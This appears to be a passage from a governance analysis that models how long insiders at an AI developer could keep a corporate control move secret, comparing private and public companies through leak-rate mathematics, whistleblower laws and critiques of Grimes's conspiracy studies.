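| OpenAI dismisses Altman | November 17, 2023 | November 17, 2023 | Company announcement | By November 24, 2023 | None | Very likely, if staff had known of the plan |
| Anthropic consolidates the trust's shares | September 17, 2026 | October 26, 2026 | Prospectus and press | By September 23, 2026 | 39 days | No, because the trust's power didn't change |
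| Anthropic's founders gain 50.1% of the general vote | November 2026 | August 18, 2026, for the plan; October 26 for the full terms | Leak, then prospectus | No duty while planning; a proxy statement before the shareholder vote | About minus three months | Three months of publicity left the 50.1% unchanged |

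## How leaks change the estimate of the extra time

The fourth premise is that nothing else reveals control moves as fast as forced disclosure. We can't tell from past cases whether this is true, because their delays ranged from nothing to more than two years and nobody can count the secrets that have never come out. But a simple model can show how slow leaks would have to be for private status to add much delay.

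### What makes a leak likely

When OpenAI announced its confidential draft filing in June 2026, it said, "We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it" (AsiaOne, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026). Anthropic had announced its own filing exactly a week earlier (Bonifacic, *OpenAI files SEC paperwork to go public*, 2026), so reporters were probably already asking whether OpenAI would be next.

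A draft like this usually passes through lawyers, auditors, bankers and much of the finance department. OpenAI's remark is therefore evidence about plans that dozens or hundreds of people know. It is little evidence about a pact among four directors, who need no bankers and don't have to write anything down. The remark also shows that expecting a leak can be enough to make a company disclose a secret, because it may prefer to announce the news in its own words.

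The number of people who know is probably the most important factor. Suppose, for illustration, that each person who knows a secret would leak it once every ten years on average, independently of the others. With ten people, the average wait for the first leak is a year. With 40 it is about three months, and with 520 it is a week.

Real people differ much more than this. Someone who was asked to join the coalition and refused may be the most likely source of a leak, since they know the plan and have no stake in it. *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (Hagen, 2022) cites research on accounting fraud that supports a similar point. If a coalition has to ask six directors to recruit the four it needs, it creates two such potential sources.

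Press interest affects whether a leak reaches the public. Many reporters cover OpenAI full time, while an employee of a small laboratory may struggle to find one interested in who sits on its board. The reporter also has to believe the source. *Snitches Get Stitches* (2020) models whistleblowing as a game in which the reporter trusts the source with some probability and the source may or may not have strong legal protection. If reporters publish only half of the leaks they receive, the average wait for a published leak doubles.

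Even a published leak may not end the delay. Hagen argues that conspirators can sometimes succeed without complete secrecy, as long as most of the relevant people don't believe the story or feel unable to act on it. A coalition can deny an anonymous report much more easily than a Form 8-K.

Share sales by staff can make leaks more or less likely. When a private company lets employees sell stock, buyers and their advisers ask who controls the company, so more people know. Employees who have sold their shares also have less to lose by talking, but those who hope to sell in the next round have a strong reason to stay on good terms with management.

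Confidentiality terms can make that reason much stronger. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that in 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter complaining that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns.

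### What whistleblower laws protect

Whistleblower laws could lead to more leaks by making it safer to speak up. But they protect only certain people who report certain things to certain recipients.

| Law | Who it protects | What they can report | To whom |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 (California) | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53's transparency rules | The state attorney general, federal authorities, superiors and some colleagues |
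| California's general whistleblower law | Any employee | A suspected violation of the law | Government bodies, superiors and colleagues who can investigate |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act (federal) | Staff of public companies and of their contractors | Suspected shareholder fraud | Federal agencies, Congress and superiors |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (federal bill) | Current and former employees and contractors | A breach of federal law connected with AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress and superiors |

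None of the four protects an employee who leaks to a newspaper, though that kind of leak would do the most to inform the public.

SB 53 also fits control moves poorly because replacing a board or pooling votes is usually legal and falls outside the law's definition of catastrophic risk. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* adds that the law covers neither contractors nor board members, so it doesn't protect an outvoted director, who may know more about the plan than anyone else outside the coalition. It is also unclear whether the employees who count as responsible for safety incidents are a few specialists or everyone who works on information security.

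An employee has a better case if the coalition ignores the developer's published safety framework, because that violates SB 53 and any employee could report it under California's general whistleblower law. The state can fine an employer only up to $10,000 for retaliating, which is little for a large developer, but the employee can also sue for damages.

The California Legislature's *CA SB53* also requires large developers to give some staff an anonymous way to report dangers internally, and to share these reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter, except for anyone the report accuses. This could easily fail if the coalition includes directors. If an employee names the only two members they know of, the company would withhold the report from those two, but any other members on the board would read it. And if the coalition needs only 60 days to prepare, the rest of the board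 might not see the report until after the vote.

If the employee goes to the attorney general instead, the state might act in time, but the public still wouldn't know. The law exempts these reports from public records requests, and the attorney general's annual summaries will be anonymized.

The federal bill, the US Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), would help more. It covers contractors, prevents companies from using contracts to waive its protections and sets no minimum number of deaths for a danger to qualify. It also covers threats to national security, whether or not a human directs the model. In the earlier example, where an executive and four engineers have sole command of a developer's strongest model, a colleague could plausibly report the danger to Congress. Sayidali and colleagues reported that senators also proposed almost the same protections in June 2026 as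 an amendment to the annual defense bill. Neither version had become law by August.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative, which supports people who raise concerns at AI companies, wants Congress to strengthen the bill. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) object to the words "failure to appropriately respond" because an employer could cite almost any response as a defense. They also want the bill to explicitly protect an employee's equity. The change that would matter most for the concealment period is their proposal to protect public disclosure when other reports have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious.

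The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of public companies who report suspected fraud, such as insiders misleading shareholders about who controls a listed developer. Staff at OpenAI mostly lack this protection. Leaks may therefore come somewhat sooner at public companies, even apart from any reporting deadline. The model below leaves out this difference and uses the same leak rate for public and private companies.

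### A simple model of leaks

The model is illustrative, and its inputs are assumptions. Suppose the coalition first agrees on day 0 and acts P days later. A public company must report this act D days after it occurs. Leaks arrive at a constant rate from day 0, with an average wait of m days, and the first leak makes everything public.

The chance that the secret survives for t days is e^(−t/m). If the company is private and has no other source of disclosure, the expected concealment period is simply the average wait for a leak. If it is public, the report ends the secret on day P + D at the latest:

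expected concealment period, private = m

expected concealment period, public = m(1 − e^(−(P + D)/m))

If the coalition plans for 60 days and a public company reports six days after the act (four business days plus a weekend), the report is due on day 66. With an average wait of 90 days for a leak, the secret has a 48% chance of lasting until then. If it does, a private coalition can expect another 90 days of secrecy, because a constant leak rate doesn't depend on how long the secret has already lasted. Private status therefore adds 48% of 90 days, or about 43 days, to the expected period of secrecy.

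| Average wait for a leak | Public company | Private company | Extra concealment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 days | 7 days | 7 days | Almost none |
| 90 days | 47 days | 90 days | 43 days |
| 365 days | 60 days | 365 days | 305 days |

The fourth premise is false in the first row and clearly true in the last. If secrets leak within about a week, the plan will almost certainly come out before the coalition acts, and the reporting deadline makes no difference. If secrets take a year to leak, nearly all of the time that the private company keeps the plan secret falls after the date when a public company would have had to report it.

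This makes the extra time very sensitive to the leak rate. If stronger whistleblower protection doubled the leak rate, the average wait for a leak would fall from 90 days to 45. That would halve the private company's concealment period, but it would cut the extra time from private status by about three quarters, from 43 days to 10.

The model applies only to control moves that a public company must report. If founders who already hold most of the votes make a voting pact that need not be reported, a public company has no disclosure deadline, so the expected concealment period is m whether the company is public or private.

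### Counting only the usable time

Most of the extra concealment comes after outsiders can no longer reverse the act. Suppose they can reverse it for 30 days, so that the point of no return is day 90. If a leak takes 90 days on average, the usable concealment period is about 57 days at the private company and 47 at the public one. Private status then adds 10 usable days instead of 43.

| Average wait for a leak | Extra concealment | Extra usable time if the act is reversible for 30 days | Extra usable time if the act is final at once |
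| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 days | Almost none | Almost none | None |
| 90 days | 43 days | 10 days | None |
| 365 days | 305 days | 19 days | None |

If the act is immediately irreversible, private status adds no usable time, however slow leaks are. In this example, outsiders could reverse the act for 30 days, so even if nobody leaked, the extra usable time couldn't exceed 24 days, which is the 30 days minus the six before the report. A longer period of reversibility raises this limit. If a court could undo the act for 180 days, private status would add about 37 usable days with an average wait of 90 days, and about 116 with an average wait of a year.

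So the effect is largest only when leaks are slow and outsiders can reverse the act for months. An extra board seat that a court could still cancel might meet both conditions if few people knew about it. An irreversible issue of shares that decide control would not meet the second, even if staff never leaked it.

These figures also assume that a public company's first required notice comes after the act. Where the proxy rules require a statement weeks before a vote, private status adds more usable time. For instance, if the statement were due on day 40 and the vote on day 60 were immediately final, a coalition that never leaked would gain 20 usable days from being private.

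### Why the best-known leak rate doesn't fit

Measuring m would be better than assuming it. The best-known attempt to measure how fast secrets leak is *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), by the physicist David Robert Grimes. Grimes wanted to test claims that scientists had faked the moon landings or were hiding a cure for cancer. He estimated a leak rate from three real scandals, then used it to estimate how long secrets on the scale of these supposed plots could last.

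Grimes calculated a lower bound for the leak rate per person from the number of people who might have known about each scandal and the time until someone exposed it. Grimes assumed that each secret had at least a 50% chance of coming out within that time. The last column below applies the lower-bound rate to a coalition of ten.

| Scandal | People counted | Years until exposure | Leaks per person per year, at least | Average wait for ten people |
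| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PRISM, a surveillance program of the National Security Agency (NSA) | 30,000 | 6 | 0.00000409 | About 24,000 years |
| Tuskegee study, in which doctors withheld syphilis treatment | 6,700 | 25 | 0.0000042 | About 24,000 years |
| Misleading forensic evidence from the FBI | 500 | 6 | 0.000245 | About 410 years |

Grimes's leak rates imply that a coalition of four founders and six colleagues could keep a secret for 24,000 years, which is absurdly long. The rates are so low mainly because Grimes counted whole institutions. His PRISM estimate, for example, uses the NSA's entire staff of 30,000, most of whom probably knew nothing about the program. He did this deliberately, because a low rate favors the supposed plotters and makes it more striking that a plot with 400,000 members would still fail.

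Better headcounts would help but wouldn't solve the problem. If the 28 analysts directly involved in the FBI's misleading hair comparisons were the only people who had known, the average wait for ten people would fall from 410 years to about 23, which is still far longer than any wait in the model above.

Hagen also objects that the three scandals are a tiny, very mixed sample that omits secrets that never came out, which makes leaks look more frequent than they are. The size of this error is unknown, and it works in the opposite direction from the inflated headcounts. Hagen cites the philosopher M Dentith's observation that the people who exposed the scandals were employees who discovered what others were doing, not conspirators themselves. For an AI developer, this suggests counting the coalition's members and anyone else who could stumble on the evidence, such as the assistant who books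 the meetings.

The formula uses the chance of at least one leak in a year as the yearly leak rate, so the rate can never exceed one leak a year, however many people know. The average wait for a leak therefore can't be as short as 7 or 90 days. In 2016 Grimes calculated that a secret shared by 714,000 drug company employees would have a 95% chance of coming out within 3.17 years. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, used 886,640 employees and got 45 weeks. Most of the change comes from counting time in weeks, which raises the maximum rate to one leak a week, and only a small part comes from the larger staff.

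Grimes's central conclusion, that very large secrets rarely last, is still plausible for other reasons. But it gives little reason to expect a leak here, because an insider coalition may need only four people. Grimes suggests that conspiracies stay secret mainly by staying small.

### Leaks don't arrive at a constant rate

If the leak rate is constant, a secret that has lasted a year is as likely to leak tomorrow as one that began today. Grimes's 2021 study calls its model "memoryless" for this reason. The assumption keeps the mathematics simple, but at least three things make it doubtful for a control move.

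The number of people who know usually grows as the act approaches. Four directors may plan alone for weeks and then bring in a lawyer, a press adviser and an interim chief executive in the last few days. After the act, how fast the number grows depends on whether other people can see the result.

*Correction* (Grimes, 2016) handles a changing rate by adding up the risk of exposure day by day. The original formula worked only for a constant rate, and some of its curves showed the chance of exposure falling as conspirators died, even though an exposed secret can't become secret again.

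Take a coalition whose average wait for a leak would be 365 days at the rate of the first 50 days, and 30 days at the rate of the last ten days before the act. The rate after the act can then go either way:

- **A visible act**, such as a dismissal. If the average wait after the act is two days, the expected concealment period is about 55 days whether the company is public or private.
- **An invisible act**, such as a quiet change in voting rights. If the rate returns to its original level, the expected concealment period is about 58 days at a public company and 282 at a private one.

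The planning is identical in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from what happens after the act. The effect of private status therefore depends more on how easily people could notice the result than on how well the coalition kept its plans secret.

Averaging across different coalitions can also distort the estimate. Suppose half of all coalitions have an average wait of 7 days and the other half 365. The overall average is 186 days, for which the formula gives about 130 days of extra concealment. But the first half gain almost nothing and the second half gain about 305 days each, so the true average is about 152 days. Long-lasting secrets also tend to belong to the coalitions that keep them best, so the longer a secret has survived, the less likely it is to leak in the coming week. This is the opposite of what people assume when they say "someone would have talked by now."

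The leak rate can rise again later, though. A falling-out, a new investor's questions or preparations for a public listing can expose an arrangement that had stayed secret for years, as happened when Uber's investors fell out with its chief executive.

### More time to defect

Keeping a secret longer also gives the coalition's members more time to change their minds. Machiavelli, whom Grimes quotes in the 2021 study, observed that many conspiracies are crushed at the very beginning and that it is almost a miracle when many people keep a secret for long. If he is right, private status may help insiders less than it seems to, because the extra time also makes a leak more likely.

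Even when leaks are possible, private status can in some circumstances keep a control move secret until it is final. Suppose a coalition at a private company and one at a public company both act on day 60, and outsiders can reverse the act until day 90. The public company has to report by day 66, so its coalition has no chance of keeping the secret until the act is final. If a leak takes 90 days on average, the private company's coalition has a 37% chance. If a member does talk before then, that coalition would usually be no worse off than the one whose company had to report.

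Defection is worse for the coalition than forced disclosure when the defector takes something away from it. A director can withdraw a decisive vote, and any member can hand over messages that prove when the group first agreed. If leaks have an average wait of 90 days, the plan has a 51% chance of surviving 60 days of preparation. That chance falls to 37% if the plan also needs all four members for a majority and each would change their mind once every two years on average. A fifth member would provide a spare vote but could also leak the plan.

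The balance also changes if the coalition uses its privacy to prepare for longer. Planning in silence is usually legal at public companies too, so private status helps mainly with preparations that would otherwise start a deadline, such as pooling more than 5% of the shares or asking many holders for their votes. Let S be the chance of success if the coalition acts now and S′ the chance if it prepares for another t days and nobody talks. If a leak or a defection would defeat the plan, waiting is worthwhile only when:

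S′ × e^(−t/m) > S

Let m be the average time until a leak or a fatal defection. Suppose another 30 days would raise the chance of success from 60% to 75% if neither happened first. If m is 365 days, waiting gives the coalition a 69% chance overall, so it should wait. If m is 90 days, waiting gives only a 54% chance, so it should act now. The two options give the same chance of success when m is about 134 days.

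The risk of defection therefore outweighs the benefit of secrecy when many people know, when the coalition needs every vote, or when more preparation would add little. Founders who trust each other and have already secured their votes face much less risk, and waiting may even help them as colleagues and investors come to depend on the new arrangement.

Publicity may also lead members of the coalition to defect, which makes secrecy more valuable to it. Ilya Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman in 2023. Within three days, after seeing how staff reacted, he changed sides and signed their letter demanding that the board resign and bring Altman back.
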